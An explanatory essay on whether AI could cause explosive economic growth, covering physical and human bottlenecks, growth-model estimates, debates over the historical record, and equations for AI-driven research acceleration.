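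Waste heat could become a problem before the supply of energy does. Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's limited capacity to absorb heat will constrain AI within decades, more than any shortage of data or capital. A fiftyfold rise in energy use, which would take 15 years at 30 percent growth, would release heat equal to about 1 percent of the sunlight reaching the surface, enough to warm the climate noticeably if the energy came from fuel or fusion. Solar panels would add less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway.

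*AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) calculates how long energy use could keep growing before it reached physical limits. At 1 percent a year, people would need the sun's entire output after about 3,000 years. At 15 percent, the paper's rate for AI infrastructure, the same formula gives about 200 years, and energy use would reach the nearer limits within decades.

Explosive growth could still begin under any of these figures. Sixteen years at 30 percent would multiply output more than sixtyfold, about as much as 2 percent growth achieves in two centuries. The harder problem, as with Hanson's factory-made workers, is how fast mines and power stations can expand. Erdil and Besiroglu's best precedent is China, which has sustained growth of about 10 percent and briefly reached about 15. They think machines could help to double that peak rate. But China could buy equipment and copy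 designs from countries that already had them, which the world economy as a whole could not do.

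## The case that work machines cannot do will hold growth back

The capital loop brings explosive growth only once machines can do nearly all the work. Until then, people must do the rest, and investment can't add workers the way it adds machines. For this reason, several economists who expect AI to become extremely capable still expect only moderate growth for decades. They argue that as machines make everything else cheap, the remaining human work will take up most of what people spend, and the economy will grow only as fast as that work improves.

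### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth often shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow growth expand. Farming's share of output and jobs, for example, has fallen towards zero as farmers have become more productive, and manufacturing's share has also fallen in many countries. Economists call this cost disease, because what the slow industries sell becomes more expensive compared with everything else.

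Suppose 100 workers make shirts or cut hair, and people want equal numbers of shirts and haircuts. At first each worker can make one shirt or give one haircut a day. Productivity in shirt-making then grows by 4 percent a year, doubling about every 18 years, while barbers never get faster.

| Shirts per worker | Shirt-makers | Barbers | Shirts and haircuts a day, each | Growth, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
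| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 11 | 89 | 89 | 0.4 |

Shirt-making keeps improving at the same rate, but it eventually employs so few people that further improvement hardly raises output. Output can never exceed 100 shirts and 100 haircuts, because more haircuts would require more than 100 barbers.

Computers account for a small and shrinking share of spending, which fits the same pattern. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that internet search is practically free, while housing and haircuts are not.

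### When half of all tasks become free

The same thing can happen among the tasks that go into a single product. In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because rubber seals called O-rings had become brittle in the cold. Kremer, whose population model started this debate, drew on the accident for a theory of production in which one bad part can ruin the whole, as Conversable Economist recounts. Jones builds on that theory in his 2026 essay. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

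To see how much weak links matter, suppose 100 workers share ten equally important tasks, with 10 workers on each. If the elasticity of substitution is one half, output is

10 / (sum of 1/level over the ten tasks)

which is 10 / (10 × 1/10), or 10. Now machines take over five tasks and do them without limit, for free. Those five drop out of the sum, so output rises to 10 / (5 × 1/10), or 20. If the 50 displaced workers then join the others, each remaining task has 20 workers, and output is 10 / (5 × 1/20), or 40.

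The table shows how many times output multiplies in this example, with results for a lower elasticity added.

| Tasks that become free | Elasticity 0.5, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stay put | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 2 | 4 | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 100 | 2.7 | 27 |

Even if machines could do nine tenths of all tasks in unlimited amounts, the remaining tenth would still limit output. How high that limit is depends greatly on whether displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time, so the gain would probably start near the lower figures and rise over time.

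Jones and Tonetti use the cautious version, in which displaced workers do not move to other jobs. Software accounts for about 2 percent of American output, so unlimited free software would raise output by 2 percent at an elasticity of one half, and by less than 1 percent at 0.3. They also consider unlimited free machines for all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. They assume this work is a third of output and calculate a gain of 18 percent at an elasticity of 0.3. If the displaced half of the workforce could do the remaining jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain would be about 48 percent by the same formula.

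According to Conversable Economist, Jones's essay gives a similar figure of 19 percent, but with cognitive work as half of all inputs. That would require an elasticity of about 0.2. All these numbers depend on the elasticity, which economists know only roughly. Any elasticity below one puts a ceiling on output, but the ceiling can be very high. At an elasticity of 0.9, making nine tenths of tasks free would multiply output a billion times, even if no workers moved to the remaining tasks.

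Jones adds that weak links may delay the benefits of AI and bring its dangers forward. AI has to improve nearly every link before it can make an economy much richer, but someone who uses it to hack the financial system only has to break one.

### How automation and steady growth can coexist

Machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. If automation raises growth, growth should have been rising all that time. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, show how it could have stayed steady instead. (The Joneses are Charles, whose work has come up throughout, and Benjamin, an economist at Northwestern University.)

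In their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. Suppose the fraction is 1 percent and the elasticity is one half. Machines then take over half the tasks in 69 years, and workers move into the other half. As in the example with moving workers, output per person quadruples, which is growth of 2 percent a year. Over the next 69 years machines take over half of the remaining tasks, and output per person quadruples again. Growth can continue at 2 percent forever, and people always have some tasks left to do.

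Two opposing forces determine the capital share, the part of income that goes to the owners of machines. Each newly automated task raises it. But as machines multiply, what they produce gets cheaper and people spend a smaller part of their income on it, which lowers the capital share. In one simulation, the capital share rises from zero and levels off at about a third. Workers still earn about two-thirds of income, although they do an ever-smaller share of the tasks, because their tasks are essential and scarce.

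This balance can fail if machines take over tasks too quickly relative to how much the economy invests. The capital share then approaches 100 percent and the capital loop comes to drive growth, even though people always have some tasks left.

The model also assumes that machines take on new tasks but never get better at old ones, which Aghion and colleagues call too extreme. When they allow machines to improve, either growth or the capital share tends to rise. They come closer to matching recent American history by alternating 30 years of automation with 30 years of none, but they claim only a superficial resemblance. Growth can therefore stay steady under constant automation, but only if conditions happen to be right.

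### When growth would run away

Aghion and colleagues also work out the conditions for a singularity, meaning growth that speeds up without limit. With an elasticity below one, machines have to take over every task. If machines can do everything in the production of goods and technology keeps improving, the growth rate rises forever but is finite at any date. If they can also do everything in research, and each discovery makes the next one easier, output becomes infinite in finite time.

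If the elasticity is exactly one, automating only some tasks can be enough to make growth explode. In one published example, machines do half the tasks in production and half in research, and past discoveries help new ones moderately (φ is one half). Growth then explodes if a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by more than half a percent. Trammell found a mistake in the published proof and supplied a correct one.

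Physical inputs such as electricity can be weak links too, just as human labour can. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have made only modest gains in efficiency and the laws of thermodynamics prevent them from improving much further. If production needs electricity, the supply of it will eventually limit how much clever machines can produce. However, this weak link is less restrictive than human labour, because machines that can't make a power station more efficient can still build a second one.

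### Seventy years of automation, projected forward

Most of the evidence on how fast machines have taken over tasks comes from estimates that Jones and Tonetti obtained with ChatGPT. In their March 2026 draft, they estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. In a typical year, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did.

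Jones and Tonetti built a model that reproduces this record, along with the capital share, and then used it to project the future. In the model, research makes machines better, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They set the elasticity at 0.3, the average in a review of earlier estimates, although other recent studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.4 to 0.7. They also assume, "via introspection", that people get better at any given task by 0.5 percent a year. They point out that a graduate today probably can't invert a matrix without a computer much better than a graduate could in 1950.

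In one version, the trends of private business as a whole continue. In the other, machines throughout the economy start improving relative to people as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business continues | Whole economy like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% a year | 4.2% a year |
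| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person in the long term | 13% above trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

The fast version begins at about twice the actual growth rate, so its dates are too early unless machines everywhere suddenly start improving much faster. All the figures are also provisional. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites an earlier estimate from the paper that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk Jones gave in the summer, puts growth in his fastest scenario at 13 percent by 2040.

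The two versions differ so much because of a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ (capital phi). If total output grows by 1 percent, the economy can afford more research and more machines, and these eventually raise income per person by Φ percent. In the long run, therefore,

growth per person = Φ × (growth per person + population growth)

which gives

growth per person = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

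If Φ is above 1, each round of growth sets off a larger one, and growth explodes. In the fast version Φ is 2.06. In the ordinary version it is 0.95, so with population growing by 1 percent a year, growth eventually settles at 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 percent a year. That is nearly ten times today's rate. Even the continuation of past trends therefore ends in something close to explosive growth, though it gets there extremely slowly. (These formulas apply when the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it.)

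A Φ of 0.95 is uncomfortably close to the dividing line. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for estimating it:

Φ ≈ (people's improvement + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)) / output growth

For private business, Φ is (0.5 + 1.7 / 0.7) / 3, or about 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be 1.3, and growth would explode. If the rate of automation ChatGPT reported were twice the true rate, Φ would be about 0.6, and growth would settle at around 1.3 percent a year. According to their own checks, halving the rate would also cut the estimated lead of machines over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Their model explains well why an acceleration could be slow, but we can't use it to determine whether Φ is above or below 1 for the American economy.

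### More code than software

The same arithmetic applies inside a single company. Besides writing code, a software firm has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

Suppose coding is a third of a software firm's work, the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of the work is one half, and AI triples the amount of code while nothing else speeds up. The firm then releases only 29 percent more software. Even unlimited code would raise its releases by no more than 50 percent.

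That ceiling would hold only as long as people do the rest of the work at the same pace. AI can also test and review code, and companies have a strong reason to automate whatever slows them down.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are exploding and will go on improving. They also accept that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit growth, and they get it themselves from a textbook model in which capital replaces labour. But they argue that such models work only if five things are all true:

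- Machines take over work quickly and throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what machines produce, and not on messy jobs, services they want from another person, or goods that need scarce physical inputs.
- Someone can buy the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- Cyberattacks using AI don't destroy a great deal of value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

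Moll and Imas think it extremely unlikely that growth will pass 10 percent in the next 10 to 15 years, and Moll has bet on a related claim. They consider 4 to 5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, but stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that this is not a forecast.

Their baseline is not pessimistic. They recommend thinking about how rich people will be before thinking about growth rates. At 4.7 percent a year, people would be twice as rich in 15 years, but at 2 percent only about a third richer. At 16.6 percent, they would be ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Probably few people who casually predict double-digit growth have such a world in mind. This exercise is a useful check on careless forecasts, but a medieval farmer would have found the industrial economy just as implausible.

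The second condition is Baumol's point, and it seems the hardest to meet. The fifth may not be necessary, because in the capital loop an economy can grow by 25 percent a year without new inventions if machine workers are cheap enough and can do every job. Fast automation and automated research would also tend to arrive together, because the same machines could do both. The list is therefore less demanding than it would be if the five conditions were separate, although the first two are still hard to meet.

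### Do bottlenecks delay growth or cap it?

Coey thinks weak links are the main reason economists and AI researchers expect such different things. But all of this section's claims about weak links are compatible with very fast growth, because a bottleneck limits how high output can rise, not how quickly it gets there.

Suppose that over 30 years machines take over nine tenths of the tasks people do now, at almost no cost, and the displaced workers move to the remaining tenth. At an elasticity of one half, output rises a hundredfold, or 16.6 percent a year. At 0.3 it rises 27-fold, or nearly 12 percent a year. Growth would thus be in double digits for a generation even though people still did a tenth of the tasks. If the displaced workers stayed idle, however, growth at the lower elasticity would be only about 3 percent a year.

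Such a transition would require machines to take over about 7.5 percent of the remaining tasks every year. That is more than four times the rate that Jones and Tonetti found for private business since 1950, and nearly twice the rate in the computer industry. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast automation will happen. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because automation could come sooner than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), by Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, cites a model by Davidson and co-authors in which fast enough automation leads to a singularity despite bottlenecks.

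Slow growth in total output can also hide large improvements. Coey (2025) argues in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that cost disease is compatible with AI transforming large parts of the economy and making people much better off. In the shirts and haircuts example, growth falls to 0.4 percent a year, but only after people have 78 percent more of both. If legal advice and medical diagnosis became almost free, they would shrink to a tiny part of spending, and further progress in them would barely affect the growth rate, even though people would still benefit from having them. This weakens the case that cost disease makes AI unimportant, but it doesn't support a prediction of explosive growth.

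The other reply is that human bottlenecks disappear if machines learn to do everything. Jones and Tonetti agree. In their model, the loop between ideas and automation eventually overcomes the bottlenecks unless people must always do some essential tasks. Moll and Imas make no claim about the economy of 2080 or 2100. Conversable Economist objects that AI can't create land or natural resources. That is true, but the objection concerns physical limits, not human work.

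It is hard to say whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks they expect people to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom, helping a patient with dementia through a confused night and playing professional sports. Better robots could probably do the rewiring, but spectators want to watch people play sports, and no improvement in machines would change that. Work that only people can do would hold back growth, however, only if people were unwilling to replace it with something else and it came to take up most of their spending.

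Jones and Tonetti ran their model with three assumptions about how far automation eventually goes. If machines eventually take over every task, the capital share rises to 100 percent and growth explodes. If the share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero without reaching it, the capital share stays close to today's level and growth keeps rising slowly. If people always have to do 3 percent of tasks, the capital share falls to zero, and growth eventually drops to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people themselves improve. In the version that continues past trends, the three paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years, so until about 2100 no one could tell from growth statistics alone which path the economy was on.

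## Whether history shows steady acceleration or a few jumps

Past growth statistics are nearly as hard to interpret as the future statistics in Jones and Tonetti's model. Few people doubt that output grows far faster now than in ancient times. The dispute is over whether the growth rate kept rising, apart from some bad centuries, or stayed low for thousands of years and then jumped.

If the growth rate rose steadily through history, something in the economy probably kept raising it, such as Kremer's loop, in which more people produce more ideas and those ideas support more people. The acceleration could resume once machines take people's place in that loop. If the growth rate rose in a few jumps, the causes may have been particular to their time. For example, growth after 1500 owed something to crops that ships brought back from the Americas, and no similar continent remains to be discovered.

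### Rerunning history with random shocks

Roodman made the most careful attempt to treat the whole record as one process. He multiplied estimates of population by estimates of income per person to get world output from 10,000 B.C. to 2019. The series rises from $1.6 billion, when 4 million people each lived on $400 a year in 1990 prices, to $73.6 trillion.

Most earlier researchers had drawn a smooth curve through such figures and treated any gap between the curve and the data as measurement error. But some gaps reflect real events with lasting effects. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people to work and invent, so it affects growth in the centuries that follow. Roodman therefore borrowed mathematics that financial economists use for share prices. In his model, output changes at each moment by a predictable amount and a random amount, and the next change starts from wherever the last one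 ended. The predictable part follows the equation for hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with output to the power B, less a small constant loss. The random part represents wars, epidemics and lucky inventions.

After estimating B at 0.55, Roodman could rerun history from 10,000 B.C. as often as he liked. In one run output became infinite by 3000 B.C., while in others it hadn't done so by the year 5000. He also ran the model forward from the actual output of 2019. The median run became infinite in 2047, with a margin of 16 years either way. The date depends on which data he used:

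| Data | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 B.C., every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since 10,000 B.C., every year after 1950 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million B.C., every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
| Output since 1 million B.C., every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Population since 10,000 B.C., every ten years after 1950 | 2175 |

Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would make infinity possible but avoidable. Instead, the chance that a simulation starting in 2019 would never reach infinity was about 1 in 10^69. This figure holds only if the equation is correct and stays correct, so it doesn't measure the chance that the equation is wrong.

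### Surprises in both directions

Roodman also tested whether the model could have predicted each period from the ones before it. For instance, he fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, although by then the model had been fitted to data that included the fast growth of the preceding decades. The four latest figures, from 1990 on, were all low compared with the simulations.

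If the model were right, high and low results would come in no particular order. A run of high results followed by a run of low ones suggests that the pattern of growth changed in the nineteenth century and again around 1960. Roodman's formal test for such clustering rejects all four versions of the output model.

With Roodman's estimates, the equation gives a growth rate of 7.1 percent for 2019, but output in his data grew by only 2.9 percent that year. The equation calculates growth from the size of the economy alone, without using its recent growth rate. If we keep B at 0.55 but start from the average growth rate of 2010–2019, 3.6 percent, the date when output becomes infinite moves from 2047 to about 2070. The original date is more than twenty years earlier because the equation has growth returning at once to a trend that it has been falling behind for decades.

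### How Roodman interprets infinity

Roodman takes the forecast of infinite output as a sign that the equation must stop working at some point because something it leaves out begins to matter. For example, new inventions take time to spread, people change their behaviour as circumstances change, and production uses up natural resources. When he added resources to a simulated economy, output still took off, but it collapsed once the resources ran out.

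Roodman concludes that the economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. In a standard growth model where output feeds back into every input, including technology and population, the economy nearly always explodes or decays. He simulated two such economies whose starting stocks of technology, capital and skills differed by a third of one percent. One exploded within two thousand years and the other never took off.

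In his essay for Coefficient Giving, he therefore uses the forecast to suggest where the economy is heading rather than to predict a date. If the long pattern continues, he expects another economic explosion of some kind, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks output could also plunge. This claim is much weaker than "infinity in 2047" and easier to defend. However, it still relies on higher output increasing the population, which stopped happening in the richer countries more than a century ago.

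### The figures before 1500

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) asked whether the old data can support any such pattern. He found that Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 B.C. seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He considers many of the other early figures close to guesses.

Estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30 percent, according to Roodman, but he explains that this is because authors copied and adjusted one another's numbers. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that the numbers are right. What We Owe the Future notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose work supplies most of the long-run income data, also drew heavily on McEvedy and Jones's atlas for population before 1500. A database built for climate research puts the uncertainty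 at 5 percent either way for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 B.C.

Income per person is no better known. For 10,000 B.C., Roodman used Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Between the few early dates with an estimate, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, it therefore drops slightly after the Black Death, although historians think the survivors in Europe became richer.

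Roodman checked whether such errors matter by moving all the figures down by their margins of uncertainty, and then all of them up. The date of infinity only moved to 2050 or 2043. This suggests that errors in the same direction matter little, but an error in the figure for a single year can matter more. In his data, annual population growth averaged 0.037 percent over the ten thousand years before the year 1 and 0.064 percent over the next fifteen centuries. If the world had 252 million people in the year 1 instead of 168 million, a difference of 50 percent and well within the margin, the two rates would be 0.041 and 0.037 percent, and growth would have slowed slightly instead of accelerating.

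### What remains without the Industrial Revolution

Even if the figures were accurate, they might not show steady acceleration. Garfinkel estimated B using population data from 10,000 B.C. up to a cutoff date, then repeated the estimate with later cutoffs. With data up to 1700, he estimated that B was between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range includes zero, which means exponential growth, so he couldn't rule out a constant growth rate. B became clearly positive only when he included data from about 1750 on.

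Giving longer periods more weight, as Kremer preferred, made B positive for most cut-off dates. But this result came mainly from one period, 10,000 to 5000 B.C., when farming began and population hardly grew. Without that period, B was again indistinguishable from zero until roughly the Industrial Revolution.

Garfinkel also explains why Kremer's test on the full record can mislead. In a world with no growth until 1700 and steady growth of 2 percent a year afterwards, the test would find a positive B because growth was faster when the population was larger, even though the growth rate had changed only once. So a positive B for the whole record shows only that there was a lasting increase in growth, which was already known.

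Garfinkel's range doesn't refute steady acceleration either, because it includes a B of 0.4, at which growth would still be hyperbolic. He concludes that we know little about growth before modern times, which seems right.

Garfinkel hoped for better evidence from archaeology. Researchers have estimated past populations in several regions by counting radiocarbon-dated human remains, charcoal and other finds. Most of their graphs show sharp spikes of growth, which the researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, and many then show flat or falling population. This pattern looks more like a few jumps than steady acceleration. But Garfinkel judged the curves from published graphs without doing his own statistical analysis, and he gave a one-in-three chance that they are useless for settling the question. People who take up farming also leave different things behind, so more finds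 may not mean more people.

### The replies to Garfinkel

In the comments on Garfinkel's post, Roodman first objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate was proportional to the size of the economy, which is the case where B equals 1. But growth accelerates with any B above zero. Garfinkel accepted this completely.

Roodman also objected that Garfinkel had no explicit model of the errors. If the errors can take any form, every curve fits, because any gap between the curve and the data can be counted as error. Garfinkel admitted that he had never said exactly what result would count in favour of steady acceleration. But he replied that with such poor data, a finding that depends on the choice of statistical method doesn't deserve much weight.

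Roodman found it quite plausible that growth had sped up in episodes. He doubted that this made a future explosion less likely, since Hanson had started from separate jumps and predicted something even more dramatic. Garfinkel partly agreed. He reasoned that growth has jumped twice, so the odds of at least one more jump should be better than even, though lower than a hyperbolic curve implies. But those odds cover a jump at any future date, even the year 2900, so they don't show how likely one is this century.

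The AI researcher Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration as the simpler explanation. A model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers than Roodman's equation, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel had listed seven ways in which industrial economies differ from farming ones, including their energy sources, laws and attitudes to commerce. Christiano replied that if seven things matter, they should change at different times and produce gradual growth, unless something made them change together.

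Garfinkel takes his answer from economic historians, most of whom, as far as he can tell, see the Industrial Revolution as a break. In Robert Allen's account, expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing. England also had unusually cheap coal to run them. The machines led to organised research, and growth then sustained itself. In this account, several changes happened together because each helped to cause the next.

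Garfinkel adds that the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with roughly thirty times as many people, made little technological progress. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kremer's theory doesn't predict which country will come first, and Christiano called Britain's lead noise. Garfinkel's comparison of North and South Korea is stronger evidence. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as the North's for much of its history, mainly because of different institutions. If institutions can hold growth down that much, removing a barrier can produce a jump without a change in population.

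Christiano also saw a sign that growth was speeding up in China, where the population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800 by the figures he had found. Garfinkel attributed most of this increase to maize and potatoes from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat, and to wider trade. Economic historians find little sign of faster innovation in China at the time, and income per person may have fallen.

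### What both sides accept

Holden Karnofsky, who writes Cold Takes, considers it undisputed that the industrial era has been much shorter than earlier eras and has had dramatically faster growth. He adds that growth may have accelerated continuously in some periods and followed distinct modes in others.

Karnofsky leans towards continuous acceleration but says his argument doesn't depend on it. He uses history mainly against the view that growth has always been steady and that predicting a break therefore requires extraordinary evidence. Both continuous acceleration and a few jumps would contradict that view. The positive case for explosive growth comes from theoretical growth models in which machines do both research and production, and it would stand even if the old data were worthless. He is right that the two arguments are separate, but this means the historical record adds less to the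 case for explosive growth than its prominence in the debate suggests.

### Which stretch of history to compare with

The choice of starting date changes the forecast more than most of the statistical details do, as a rough calculation from Roodman's output series shows. For each starting date, the calculation compares growth in the first stretch with the 3.6 percent annual growth of 2010–2019 and finds the value of B that would connect the two. The last column extends that trend forward from the recent growth rate.

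| Start | First stretch | Growth then, % a year | Implied B | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 B.C. | to the year 1 | 0.04 | 0.52 | about 2070 |
| 1500 | to 1700 | 0.19 | 0.56 | about 2070 |
| 1913 | to 1950 | 1.8 | 0.25 | about 2130 |
| 1950 | to 1960 | 4.7 | −0.12 | never |

Starting in 10,000 B.C. or in 1500 gives almost the same result, since both periods include the Industrial Revolution. Starting in 1913, the closest date to 1900 with an output figure in the series, gives much weaker acceleration, and even that is partly because two world wars and the Depression held growth down early in the period. Starting in 1950 gives a slowdown. For income per person in frontier economies, growth is roughly steady even with a start in 1900.

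How much the recent slowdown counts depends on whether we measure history in years or in doublings of output. The period since 1500 is about 4 percent of the time since 10,000 B.C. but contains eight of the fifteen or so doublings. Christiano argues for counting doublings, because he expects growth to speed up after the economy has grown by some multiple rather than after a set number of years. This makes the poor data from before 1500 less important, which helps his case. But it gives more weight to the years since 1960, in which output has doubled three times without any lasting acceleration.

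*Hyperbolic growth*, an archived blog discussion, includes an argument that the recent slowdown is apparently unprecedented and is weak evidence that the fastest growth is behind us. World output has doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth has fallen from around 6 percent to 3.5 percent. Roodman's figures show a lower peak, 5.0 percent a year in the 1960s, but also a decline since then. By contrast, output didn't double even once during the slump between 200 B.C. and the year 1000. DeLong, whose early output series Hanson used, also places the great break in the past. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2017), he dates it from 1750 and sees the years from 1870 to 2010 as setting the patterns for future growth.

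We can't choose the right period from statistics alone, because the choice depends on what we assume about the next century. If people continue to do most of the research and the essential work, the period since 1900 is the best guide, since it is the only one in which new technology improved living standards without leading to ever more people. If machines can do that work and output pays for more of them, the economy will more closely resemble the world before the demographic transition, when higher output supported more people. The older record is then relevant, although its data are the worst.

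### Curves without causes

Even perfect data would leave the cause open, because different processes can produce the same curve. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution, explained in the comments on Garfinkel's post that each new technology raises output only once. When tractors replace ploughs, the first farms to buy them gain the most, later ones gain less, and output stops rising once every farm has one. If such improvements come close together, total output seems to follow a smooth exponential curve. Howes added that a great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, since nearly everyone worked in farming. Technological progress could therefore have been speeding up for centuries before it noticeably affected total output.

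Continuous acceleration can also look like a few jumps. Christiano simulated growth that accelerated continuously but with random shocks, and found that two unrelated curves joined together often fitted the results well. An observer would see a revolution at the join, although nothing special had happened there.

A fitted curve can therefore show that growth rates have changed enormously, which is a good reason not to assume that 2 percent growth is fixed. Whether the cause of that change still operates, and whether machines could replace any part of it that has stopped, can't be determined from the curve. Christiano concludes only "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record, and he looks at current developments in technology to make a forecast.

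## Whether machine researchers can outpace the growing difficulty of ideas

AI companies already use their systems to help build better ones. If each better system is also a better researcher, the old loop between people and ideas could start again inside the AI industry, without population growth. But Bloom and colleagues showed that ideas also get harder to find. Economists can express the balance between these two forces as one number with a threshold at 1, and current estimates fall on both sides of it.

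### The research equation with machines in it

In Jones's equation, technology (A) improves faster when there are more researchers (R) and slower when ideas are harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes how several recent papers adapt this equation to AI. They let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research a given amount of computing power can do. If C is computing power, the number of machine researchers is

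R = C × A

Doubling the number of researchers usually less than doubles the useful work, because some of them duplicate one another's efforts. The equation therefore raises R to a power λ (lambda), which is at most 1. With β (beta) for Jones's 1 − φ, the rate at which ideas get harder, it becomes

growth rate of A = g × (C × A)^λ / A^β

which simplifies to

growth rate of A = g × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

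If computing power is fixed, better software adds machine researchers, which speeds progress through λ, but improving the software also uses up the easier ideas, which slows progress through β. The ratio λ / β, called the returns to research, is the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates without limit if this ratio is greater than 1 and fades if it is smaller.

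Suppose efficiency first doubles in 12 months and researchers duplicate no work, so λ is 1. With returns of 2, each doubling raises the growth rate by 41 percent. The doublings take 12 months, 8.5 months, 6 months, 4.2 months and so on. The full endless sequence adds up to 41 months, at which point efficiency is infinite. With returns of one half, each doubling halves the growth rate. The doublings take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months, so after 15 years efficiency has risen only 16-fold.

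Jones puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips and 3 for the American economy as a whole. With no duplication, the returns are 5 for chips and a third for the economy. If machines did all the research, chip technology would be far above the threshold and technology in general far below it.

Even with returns below 1, progress continues as long as companies keep adding computing power. If computing power grows at a steady rate c, efficiency eventually grows at the rate λc / (β − λ). If λ is 1, efficiency grows as fast as computing power when β is 2, and five times as fast when β is 1.2. The threshold therefore determines whether AI progress can keep accelerating without new chips, but AI could still improve very quickly without reaching it.

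### How long each round takes

Ord's main contribution is to account for the time each improvement takes. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of cycles can happen before any given date. Each cycle adds a finite amount, however large, so efficiency can't become infinite by that date.

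An infinite result in a finite time requires cycles that shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving each time is fast enough, as with the doubling times in Slate Star Codex's example. But if the cycles take a year, then half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, they shrink too slowly, and the total time grows without limit.

Ord doubts that companies can shorten the cycles indefinitely. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process could take decades, and designing a better way to train large models takes months. An AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software through which it uses tools, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a system better, and the gains from rewriting it would probably run out soon if nothing else changed.

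If each cycle in the example with returns of 2 brings one doubling and can't take less than three months, the fifth doubling takes three months, and so does every later one. Efficiency then grows at a steady 16-fold a year. Ord expects something like this sequence, with acceleration followed by very fast exponential growth and finally a plateau. He stresses that even a fixed tenfold speed-up would be dangerous, since it would pack a decade of AI progress into each year.

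This also limits what we can learn from measuring returns today. Whether growth runs to infinity depends on the entire future path, including how far companies can cut the generation time. Ord treats measured returns above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because returns can change as AI improves.

### Cheaper AI and more able AI

Another weakness of the equation is that it treats many poor researchers as a substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

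Tadepalli separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that machines can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. The tasks substitute poorly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so the weakest ones limit overall progress.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people eventually hold back progress, as barbers did in Baumol's economy. If only capability improves, companies spread the same computing power over more tasks, so they have no more machine researchers than before. Both kinds of progress therefore need returns above 1, and in the long run the lower of the two returns determines how AI progress changes.

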